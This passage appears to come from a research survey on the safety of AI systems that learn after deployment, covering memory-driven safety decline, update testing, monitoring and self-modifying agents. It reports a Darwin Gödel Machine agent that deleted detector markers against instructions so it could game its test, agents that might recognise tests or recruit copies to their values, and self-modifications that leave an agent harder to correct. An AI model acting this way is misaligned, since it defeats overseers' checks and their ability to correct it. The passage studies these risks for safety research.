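All the experiments above changed a model's weights by training it on examples researchers had chosen. Commercial agents mostly learn by writing notes instead, which leaves their safety-trained weights unchanged. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaving the weights unchanged keeps these agents safe.

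They had agents built on seven frozen models carry out harmless tasks, on simulated websites or in a simulated household, and store lessons from them. The agents then received harmful tasks, with the three most relevant lessons added to each prompt. As a control, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with an equally long expansion of the ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out:

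| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer prompts had little effect, so the content of the memories was responsible. According to Zhao and colleagues, a record of completed tasks shows an agent how to get things done but not when to refuse. A note on lighting a stove is harmless by itself, but it helps an agent carry out an instruction to start a fire. Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe, and their safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

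Adding memories of refusals to the store largely prevented the decline, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. A company using this method would have to decide how many of those tasks it was willing to lose to limit the decline.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger drop in a coding agent. After the agent worked through a set of software problems three times and saved strategies from them, its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests that resulted in working malicious code rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

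Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. It stayed safe until about round 60, when its unsafe answers rose sharply. According to the logs, it had just received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions, so the timing is weak evidence of when such a change would happen. But it shows how a single customer could change the way an agent treats later customers.

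Shao and colleagues also studied models that train their own weights on coding problems they write themselves. These models became less safe as training went on, even though nobody gave them harmful data. A later round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it began training itself.

These experiments come closer to learning in use than fine-tuning does, because the agents learned mostly from their own activity. But the websites, homes and customers were simulated, and none of the experiments followed a commercial product. The best-documented commercial case is still OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

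### Could a system's goals change?

An agent that stops refusing may just have become worse at applying its old goals, without acquiring new ones. Subramani and colleagues describe three ways in which learning after release might change the goals themselves.

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, the tasks come from whoever uses the system, and nobody has selected them for safety. Subramani and colleagues compare this with people at work, where lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time and salespeople may become more manipulative. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it, so an agent that does well has learned to help someone deceive a teacher.

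This route has the most evidence. The fine-tuning results show that narrow training can have broad effects, and Shao and colleagues' self-training results show that safety can decline without any harmful data. No one knows whether months of ordinary office work would make a leading model less safe in the same way. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that better character training will make a model's values harder to override.

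A system that reflects on its values might come to see many separate ones as examples of one simpler value. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization. His main human example is a person who starts with common moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about total welfare. The result may be welcome, such as more concern for animals, or terrible, as when someone who wants only to eliminate suffering decides it would be best to eliminate everyone who could suffer.

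Subramani and colleagues give several reasons why an agent might reflect in this way. It may rank one goal above others to settle a conflict between them, for instance when an honest answer would help someone do harm. It may face a situation where people have no clear preferences for it to follow. A developer may even encourage reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, which expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its core values after thinking them through. A new belief about the world can also change values. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, came to think that there is no deep fact about personal identity, and concluded that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's.

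An agent with a lasting memory could save such a conclusion and act on it for months, so continual learning could make reflection more dangerous. This argument is still conjecture. Subramani and colleagues cite no experiment in which an agent reorganised its values this way, and they say other researchers disagree with them about what would trigger it. An agent could also think hard about how to reach a goal without ever questioning the goal. If agents do reflect, readable reasoning and notes would give people a chance to notice a worrying conclusion before the agent acts on it.

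**Spread between copies.** A company may run thousands of copies of one agent and have them share a memory so that each doesn't have to learn the same lesson separately. One copy's mistake can then reach all of them. If Shao and colleagues' service agent had shared its notes, one generous refund could have affected every branch of the business.

Goals could spread through the same channel. Subramani and colleagues draw on an argument by Alex Mallen that some values are especially likely to spread because they give an agent a reason to influence other copies. If 10 agents out of 1,000 want their values to prevail in the long run, and each of them, including new recruits, persuades one more agent a week, there will be 640 after six weeks. Agents that only want to finish today's invoices have no reason to recruit others, however many there are at the start.

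The direct spread of goals through a shared memory remains a prediction, though copies of coding agents already share instruction files. There is some evidence for a slower kind of spread that depends on people. Subramani and colleagues describe chatbot personas that got users to post prompts online so that other people could bring up the same persona.

### Limits on what an update can change

All these risks depend on what kind of update a system can make. Subramani and colleagues distinguish bounded updates, which keep a system close to the version its developers tested, from unbounded ones, which can take it any distance from that version. They also distinguish readable updates, such as text notes, from opaque ones, such as most changes to weights. Both distinctions are matters of degree. Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public access to agents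 whose updates are both unbounded and opaque, but that companies may use such agents internally for difficult research.

For weights, a bound could take the form

$$d(w_t, w_0) \le B \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $w_0$ is the tested checkpoint, $w_t$ is the version at time $t$, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $B$ is the limit. The distance has to run from the tested checkpoint. If a company only limits each day's change to one unit, the system could still be 100 units away after 100 days.

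Guo and colleagues' results show why restricting which changes fine-tuning can make may not be enough to preserve safety training, since the permitted changes can still add up. They confined fine-tuning to a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that is also used in some test-time training. After 100 examples, the Llama 3.1 version with the most safety training carried out 11.0% of harmful requests, compared with 59.6% without this restriction. After 5,000 examples, the figure with the adapter was 31.2%.

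It is also hard to choose a good measure of distance, because people want to limit changes in behaviour, and the distance between weights is a poor substitute for that. In one part of the final layer, training on 100 harmless examples made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to the most damaging change in the weights, but made answers to science questions only 1.2 times as sensitive. A further change of a given size could therefore harm refusals much more than knowledge.

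Written notes are easier to check and undo than changes to weights. But Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe through notes that were individually harmless, so a reviewer who checked each one for dangerous content would have approved them all. Text files are also easier to copy than weights, so an agent that stored its whole personality in them could more easily set up copies of itself elsewhere.

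Learning after release could make some faults easier to fix. When an agent behaves badly in a situation its developers had not foreseen, they could train it on that situation at once. Subramani and colleagues think this might work better than the usual quick fix, rewriting the system prompt, but they note that a method that teaches new skills well may not be as good for teaching values. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them more fully, if it is honest.

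A system that learns after release might also understand its users better. After months of working with an accountant, an agent could know that "clear out this folder" never means the tax records, while a system without memory would have to guess or ask. But the GPT-4o update shows that learning from users can go wrong.

*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems learn safety continually. A system would start within a verified safety margin, and every update would have to bring it back within that margin. If both conditions held, the system would stay safe after any number of updates, by the same logic as mathematical induction. If it left the margin anyway, its operators would halt it, reconsider the margin and rebuild the system from a verified checkpoint.

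This is a proposal and not an experiment, and it needs very reliable checks. Suppose each daily update has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe and passing its check. The chance that no unsafe update passes in the first 100 days is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Halting and rebuilding would limit the damage from a bad update, but only after somebody noticed it.

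## How can a system be tested if it will change later?

AI companies mostly train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that freezing the weights keeps the evaluation valid until the company releases the next version. If the model keeps learning after release, the evaluation starts to go out of date as soon as people use the model.

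The post imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with exploiting known flaws. Over the next six months it works with security researchers and learns more about attack techniques. It also learns that users who argue with a refusal often have a good reason, so it refuses less. Nobody has attacked CodeBot, but its test results are out of date. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them, in which case repeating the old tests would not reveal the change.

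Testing a system again after every change would be expensive. Current evaluations cost too much to run continually, as Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 conference talk with slides updated in February 2026. In one of the talk's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company uses its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

A model's behaviour can also drift from what was tested even when its weights are frozen. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations drifted from their usual helpful-assistant manner during long coding sessions, and that summarising the older part of the session did not reliably reset them. The comparison between models is based mainly on one session, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

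### The arithmetic of frequent updates

Suppose again that each update has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss. With four updates a year, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 4%. An update every five hours, which is roughly how often Cursor can retrain Composer, adds up to 1,752 a year. The expected number of serious faults is then 17.5, and the chance of having none is about one in 44 million.

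These assumptions may overstate the risk of frequent updates. Five hours of training usually changes a model much less than three months of work does, so each update may carry less risk. To keep the yearly chance of a fault at 4%, each of the 1,752 updates would need a risk of about one in 44,000, or about 1/438 of the risk of a quarterly update. This is possible, but a company could not show it from its record alone. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 131,000 updates in a row without a serious fault, which would take 75 years.

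The count also leaves out how long each fault lasts. If every faulty version stays in use until a good update replaces it, both products are faulty for an average of 1% of the year, or 3.65 days. The slow product has a small chance of a fault that lasts three months, while the fast one has many faults that last five hours each.

However, the next update may not remove the fault. OpenAI took about four days to start rolling back the flattering GPT-4o update. If each of the 17.5 faults lasted four days, the fast product would be faulty for up to 70 days a year. With the same four-day response, the slow product would be faulty for an average of about four hours a year. A company that updates every few hours therefore needs to find and reverse faults within hours.

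The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same tests check every update. If they miss a kind of fault, as OpenAI's missed sycophancy, they can miss it in update after update. In the extreme case, either every update in a year is faulty or none is. The chance of having any fault that year is then only 1%, but a company that does have one has a faulty product all year.

### How acceptable updates add up to a worse product

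An update can also be slightly worse than the version it replaces, but not by enough for anyone to reject it. Many such updates can together do a lot of damage. Drug researchers call the same problem in their field bio-creep. Some trials only require a new drug to be not much worse than an existing one, so if each new drug is compared with the last one to pass, the standard can gradually fall.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem in software that diagnoses a disease. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rose. The margin allows useful updates that lower one score slightly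 but raise the other by more.

In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the score that fell alternated from one update to the next. If both scores start at 80%, they are 77.5% and 81.25% after one update, and both are 78.75% after two. Each update satisfies the rule, but after ten updates both scores are down to 73.75%.

Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies, which had to judge each update from a limited sample of patients. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version in three of the simulations:

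| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and improve | Developer retrains on more and more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

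Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep. Comparing it with the original prevented bio-creep, but once the product had improved, the original was so easy to outperform that the policy approved about 42 updates, some of them much worse than versions already in use. Never updating was the safest choice when the proposed updates were bad, but it missed a 38-point gain in sensitivity when the developer had more data to learn from.

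The policy in the last row is one of two remedies Feng and colleagues proposed. It requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds, because every test has some chance of passing a bad update and those chances add up. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. The other remedy works similarly but gives the developer extra allowance for each update that proves clearly better than the last benchmark.

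These safeguards slow down good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, specificity over the run averaged 75.3% under the strict policy, 77.0% under the policy of comparing each proposal with the latest version, and 79.0% when everything was approved.

The guarantees also assume that the patient population stays the same, yet a change in patients is one of the main reasons for updating medical software. In a simulation where changing conditions sometimes made bad updates look better for a while, the strict policy averaged 68.7% specificity, below the 71.1% for never updating. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), tries to remove the assumption.

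Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the whole product every couple of years, while an automatic policy approves updates in between. Such a review would be even more useful for a chatbot, which has far more than two qualities that could get slightly worse with each update.

### Why a test set wears out

All these comparisons need test data, and good test data is scarce. The FDA's research project page *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* notes that assembling a new test set for every change may be impractical, especially when changes are small or frequent. Developers are therefore tempted to reuse the old set.

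Reusing a test weakens it because the developer learns something about its particular cases from each result. Suppose a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement on a test set. A developer who tries 20 such changes, with independent results, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one that looks like an improvement. If the developer then builds on the changes that seemed to help, later versions fit the chance features of the test set more and more closely.

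In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model against the same 100 test cases. The initial model was the best possible, so every change would make it worse. The developer kept adjusting irrelevant parts of the model in whatever direction had passed before. Without any correction for repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one inferior change 75% of the time. By the end, the test results indicated an improvement of at least 0.02, while true performance had fallen by an average of 0.025, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking of patients.

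The procedure hid the exact scores and told the developer only whether each change had passed, but this was not enough. The test also has to become harder to pass. The simplest correction divides the total error allowance equally among all the tests that the developer might run after any sequence of passes and failures. For 15 updates there are $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$ such tests, so a total allowance of 10% leaves about 0.0003% for each, which makes the test so strict that it blocks many good updates.

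Feng, Pennello and colleagues found two ways to make the correction less strict. When an update passes, its share of the allowance goes to later tests. The developer can also commit in advance to a planned series of updates, which allows a smaller correction if the actual updates turn out to be similar to the planned ones. In a simulation where most updates were real improvements, an average of two updates passed under the simplest correction and 5.5 under the best new method.

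A learning system can also adapt to the test on its own. Chan warns that a model may overfit to continually repeated evaluations, especially if it learns from their results. Testers can reduce this risk by switching off learning during a test and keeping the results away from the system.

### Testing whole paths of behaviour

Evaluators cannot test a general-purpose system after every change if it learns separately from each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing its trajectory instead, the path its abilities and tendencies follow as it gains experience. They want evaluators to map where a system could end up and to forecast where a particular copy is heading.

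The mapping would happen in a sandbox, a controlled environment where many copies of the system go through long series of sessions. Testers could write some of the inputs, including hostile ones. Simulated users could supply others by reacting to what the system does, and the system could choose some of its own tasks. At regular intervals, the testers would pause learning, measure how the system behaves, and then resume learning.

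A monitor would then learn from these records to forecast the system's behaviour. Each example would pair the system's current state and its next experiences with the behaviour that testers later measured. After release, the monitor might predict that an agent will start approving unsafe payments if it keeps serving its current customers, and the company could intervene first. The monitor should also indicate how uncertain each forecast is.

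Researchers have started to build tests of this kind. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal-assistant agents on 48 sequences of tasks. In each sequence, an agent first worked through ordinary tasks that encouraged it to update its instructions, memory or tools. The testers then switched off learning and gave tasks that could be completed safely to both the agent and a copy that had never learned. Learning raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the agents that had learned failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the copies failed none. One agent had written a tool that hid sensitive details only if asked to.

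The gap in safety failures is partly due to the method, because the software searched for tests that the unchanged copy would pass and the changed copy would fail. Across all the tasks tried during the search, the failure rate was 32.2% with learning and 24.3% without it. These rates are better evidence of the general effect, though they still come from a search for failures.

A single test at the end of a learning path can miss what happened along the way. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested trading agents before any learning and after each of five opportunities to update their notes or skills. Losses of earlier abilities were concentrated in a minority of paths. With one learning method, SkillOpt, the average loss was 0.5 points greater than for an agent that did not learn, but the average over the worst tenth of cases was 5.2 points greater. Testers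 who follow only a few paths could easily miss the bad ones. Most of the other methods did better than the agent that did not learn, so learning does not always cause forgetting.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that might prevent trajectory testing from working. One is sensitivity to small initial differences, which also limits weather forecasts. If two copies of a system differ by 0.1% on some measure and the gap doubles every session, the gap exceeds 100% after ten sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about three sessions.

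The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. Suppose a customer service agent decides each refund by reading three random notes from its memory and following the majority. If a share $x$ of the notes favours refunds, the chance that it grants one is

$$3x^2(1-x) + x^3 = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

If its new notes record what it did and replace the old ones, this becomes the next value of $x$. Starting from 40%, the share goes to 35%, 28%, 20% and 10%, and eventually the agent refuses everyone. Starting from 60%, it goes to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90%, and eventually the agent pays everyone. A tester whose runs all started below 50% would never see the agent become generous. An attacker could make it generous by adding enough notes to push the share above 50%, and it would stay that way after the attacker left.

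These obstacles are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Two runs that start almost identically and end far apart are enough to show sensitivity, but many safe runs don't show that every run will be safe. By the 3/n rule, even after 300 safe runs in a realistic sandbox, up to 1% of paths could still be unsafe. That would be 10,000 people in a service with a million users.

Developers may be able to design systems that are easier to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that make small differences shrink over time, limits on how much experience a system can accumulate, and circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. Some choices involve trade-offs, such as rewarding a system for exploring, which makes it less likely to stay in one end state but may make it more sensitive to small differences.

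One objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this. That is fair, but it leaves open what a company should do if the experiments go badly. Others might object that testing agents before release is already hopeless because users build their own agents around a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as another reason to study how agents develop.

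Another objection is that existing output filters are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that filters may miss new abilities or detect them too late. Developers might also say that they already explore possible behaviour by fine-tuning models and attacking them before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is similar, but argue that these methods don't account for what a particular copy will experience. Finally, traditional research on learning systems often involves testing after every step, which works for a narrow system with a short list of tasks but not for millions of separate assistants.

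### What practical safeguards miss

Companies that update their products now can't wait for reliable forecasts. A basic precaution is to run each update on a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that earlier versions handled correctly. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set from changed conditions, and measuring how often two consecutive versions make different decisions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big],$$

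where $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering it or refusing. Suppose two versions each refuse 50 of 1,000 requests, but the new one answers 20 that the old one refused and refuses 20 that the old one answered. The refusal rate hasn't changed, but $D$ is 4%, and engineers know which 40 requests to inspect. The measure misses a changed answer if both versions still answer, so *RADE* pairs it with checks of correctness.

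Comparing only consecutive versions misses slow drift, so a company also needs to compare every update with a fixed reference version. But the reference can become outdated. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that an agent's earlier test scores can mislead after its permissions change, because an action that was allowed during the test may no longer be allowed.

Some tests still work after such changes. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks the relationships between a system's answers. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change. This test would miss a car that broke the law equally often at both times.

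Scheduled tests will miss a drop in performance if the model recovers before the next test. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested models after every training update and found sharp drops just after the models moved to a new task. However, such frequent testing takes a lot of computing. Whoever runs the tests should also have some independence. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI agents that act in the physical world, recommends that the mechanism proposing an update should not be the only one evaluating it.

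In a staged release, the company gives an update to a small share of users and expands it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a fault that the tests missed. If the fault affects one request in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once. A large service can reach that number within minutes, but somebody still has to recognise the fault. Staged release misses problems that take months to appear, and it can miss a fault that users like, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o did. It also works poorly for assistants that learn separately from each user, because the first group's versions soon differ from everyone else's.

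Monitoring continues after release. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read an agent's written reasoning before the agent acted. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changes to instructions or memories, but only 54.8% of those caused by changes to tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

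A monitor that developers tuned on the released version may also become less accurate as the system changes. User reports can miss a gradual decline in accuracy. *AEGIS*, a paper proposing a system for overseeing medical AI, notes that the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture such a decline because no single moment counts as a reportable event.

Researchers might eventually monitor the inside of a model instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking after each batch of updates whether the parts of a model that produce refusals are still intact. If researchers could identify 50 such parts, checking them might take less work than trying thousands of prompts, and might give a warning before the model's behaviour changed. The Initiative acknowledges that the tools to do this do not exist yet. Until they do, it suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learns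 and testing the model again whenever it differs too much from the evaluated version.

When monitoring finds a fault, rollback can quickly restore an earlier version, but it removes the fault only where it is applied. If one agent has passed a bad skill to others, restoring the first agent leaves their copies in use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends further tests after a rollback before anyone claims that the system has recovered. It adds that a copy may have gained more authority in its new role, so counting the copies isn't enough. Rollback also can't undo what a system has already done, such as sending a payment or injuring someone.

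Many update systems keep the current version whenever a proposed replacement fails its tests, but the current version may also be unsafe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* found that this rule can keep an unsafe agent running after tests have detected its failure, because each proposed repair isn't good enough or is rejected for another reason. A company needs a separate rule for that case, such as switching off the affected function until a repair passes.

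## What changes when a system can rewrite itself?

The safeguards described so far depend on someone outside the system deciding which updates to keep. A self-modifying system can change its own code or how it learns, so it may also be able to change how that decision is made.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that such changes could have enormous effects. If people built a machine that surpassed them at every intellectual task, including designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that Good expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence rapidly in this way. Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement.

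Good's argument is a reason to expect repeated improvement, but it doesn't show how far the improvement would go. If the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each instead adds 10% more than the one before, the total grows without limit. Good's conclusion therefore depends on whether designers get better faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

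### Changing the rule, not just the weights

When a user reports a spam message, the updating spam filter adds $0.5 \times (1-p)$ to each weight involved. The weights change, but the formula and the step size of 0.5 stay fixed, so engineers can work out some limits before release. One report can raise each of the filter's two weights by at most 0.5, so it can raise a message's total by at most 1.

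If the filter could choose its own step size, it might go back over old mail, calculate that a step of 0.05 would have led to fewer mistakes, and switch to that. This may be sensible, and Goodman and Yih's filter used an even smaller step. But a first spam report would then raise the probability for a "prize" message from 0.50 to only 0.51, instead of 0.62, and the user would need 12 reports to match the effect that one used to have. If the filter chose a larger step instead, the engineers' limit would no longer hold.

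In notation, the update rule $U$ now has its own update rule, $V$:

$$w_{t+1} = U_t(w_t, e_t), \qquad U_{t+1} = V(U_t, w_t, e_t).$$

$V$ may be fixed, or the system may be able to change it too. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, note that many current systems keep what they learn without necessarily changing how they learn. SEAL, for instance, writes its own training material, but a fixed procedure does the training.

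### Accepting a change only with a proof

A system that rewrites itself needs a way to decide which changes to accept. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed that it should accept only changes it can prove useful. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design that starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms, which are statements it may assume. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the resources each computation uses, and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also define a utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise, such as its expected reward over its remaining lifetime.

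The search works like this:

1. The machine runs many short programs that generate proofs. In round $i$, a program with starting probability $P$ gets up to $2^i P$ steps. In round 10, for example, a program with a probability of 1/4 gets 256 steps and one with a probability of 1/32 gets 32.
2. A program may write a candidate replacement for the machine's code, together with a proof about it.
3. A checking routine looks for a proof that ends in the statement

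$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1).$$

4. If it finds one, and there is still time before $t_1$, the machine hands control to the replacement. The replacement may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it kept its current code, including finding a better replacement later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber proved that every accepted change is the best available in this sense if the axioms are consistent. If they contradict each other, the machine can prove anything, including that a harmful rewrite is useful.

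The machine doesn't have to calculate exact utilities to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If making the change takes a tiny share of the machine's remaining life, its benefit may be easy to prove.

The design is limited by what the machine can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a program could list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must ignore improvements that it can't prove, and a real one would also miss those whose proofs didn't fit in its memory or its remaining time. Requiring proof would rule out most useful changes to today's AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training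 and on the task, and nobody knows how to write axioms for those.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

Relying on proof also causes problems when a system designs a successor that will rely on proof too. Suppose an agent may act only after proving that the action deletes no customer files, and it is designing a faster successor with the same rule. It can't check in advance every action the successor might consider, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

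If the successor uses the same logic, the agent has to prove that its own logic is reliable. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result closely related to Gödel's, rules this out. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ has a proof". For any logic strong enough for arithmetic,

$$\text{if the logic proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then it proves } P.$$

The agent can therefore prove "if this action has a safety proof, it is safe" only for actions that it can already prove safe itself, so it cannot leave that work to its successor. It could give the successor a weaker logic that it can prove reliable, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

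A Gödel machine can run into this problem when the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new version hasn't found yet. The problem doesn't stop people from verifying a particular program, as they did with seL4, because they can reason about the program from outside and the program doesn't have to prove that their logic is sound.

### Accepting a change that passes tests

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof requirement with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and Python code that gives the model instructions and two tools. The agent can rewrite the Python code but not the model's weights. Each round goes as follows:

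1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its code to add it. The result is a new agent.
3. The software tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

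Keeping the weaker agents proved useful. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the line leading to the best agent twice fell below its own parent's score before improving again. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues reported these results:

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
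| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

Changes to the surrounding software more than doubled the score of a frozen model, although the models are old and the scores are low by the standards of late 2026. The best agents could, for example, replace a single piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, or make several attempts and have another model pick the best. These changes also helped with models that were not used in the search. The two Polyglot results show the effect of reusing a test set. The gain was 24 points on the tasks that guided the search, but 16.5 on the whole benchmark.

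Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving agents. The main design assumes this link. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that relies less on that assumption and guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole family line.

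The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its archive or its method of choosing parents. In the notation above, $U$ changed but $V$ was fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents make the modification procedure itself editable.

### How an agent gamed its test

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine work on a fault in the underlying model. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, such as a set of software tests, and invented the results. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent that avoided this and used tools every time could score up to 2.

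One agent scored 1.67 without gaming the detector, partly by removing invented tool calls from the output. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector could not detect invented tool results, so the model could go on producing them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of gaming was more frequent when they left it visible.

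A proof requirement would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's designers had used the same score as its utility function, the machine might have proved that deleting the markers was an improvement. Both methods depend on people choosing the right thing to maximise.

But testing gives up other protections. A proof covers every case that the axioms describe, including the effects of a change on later changes, while a test covers only the tasks in it. Test results are also noisy. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 60 tasks and 7 with 200, so an agent that is slightly worse than its parent can easily look better. An agent could also become less safe in ways that don't affect its score on a coding benchmark. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify such faults over generations. They ran their agents in isolated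 environments with time limits and found no malicious behaviour.

What testing offers in return is that it works on real systems, where proofs of usefulness are out of reach.

### Can people still correct it?

A self-modifying system could behave well today and still become harder to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that safety tests should cover this risk. They call an agent teachable if it can still absorb corrections, new rules and new goals after any series of self-modifications that its controls permit.

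Ordinary tests can miss the problem, as the spam filter shows. Before the first report, the versions with steps of 0.5 and 0.05 both give every message a probability of 0.50. To tell them apart, a tester has to give both the same reports and compare how far their probabilities move. Wang and colleagues propose a similar test for AI agents, using a fixed set of corrections. A correction should also carry over to similar cases. If someone tells an agent not to send one patient's records to a supplier, it should stop sending other patients' records too.

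An agent that can rewrite itself could become less teachable in at least three ways. It might discard the internal features it needs to recognise something like deception, because those features don't raise its score. It might give corrections less weight than task rewards. Or it might start rejecting any later change that would make it easier to correct. None of these requires a wish to resist people. For example, a filter might reduce the size of its learning step only because doing so leads to fewer mistakes, but it would then learn less from each correction.

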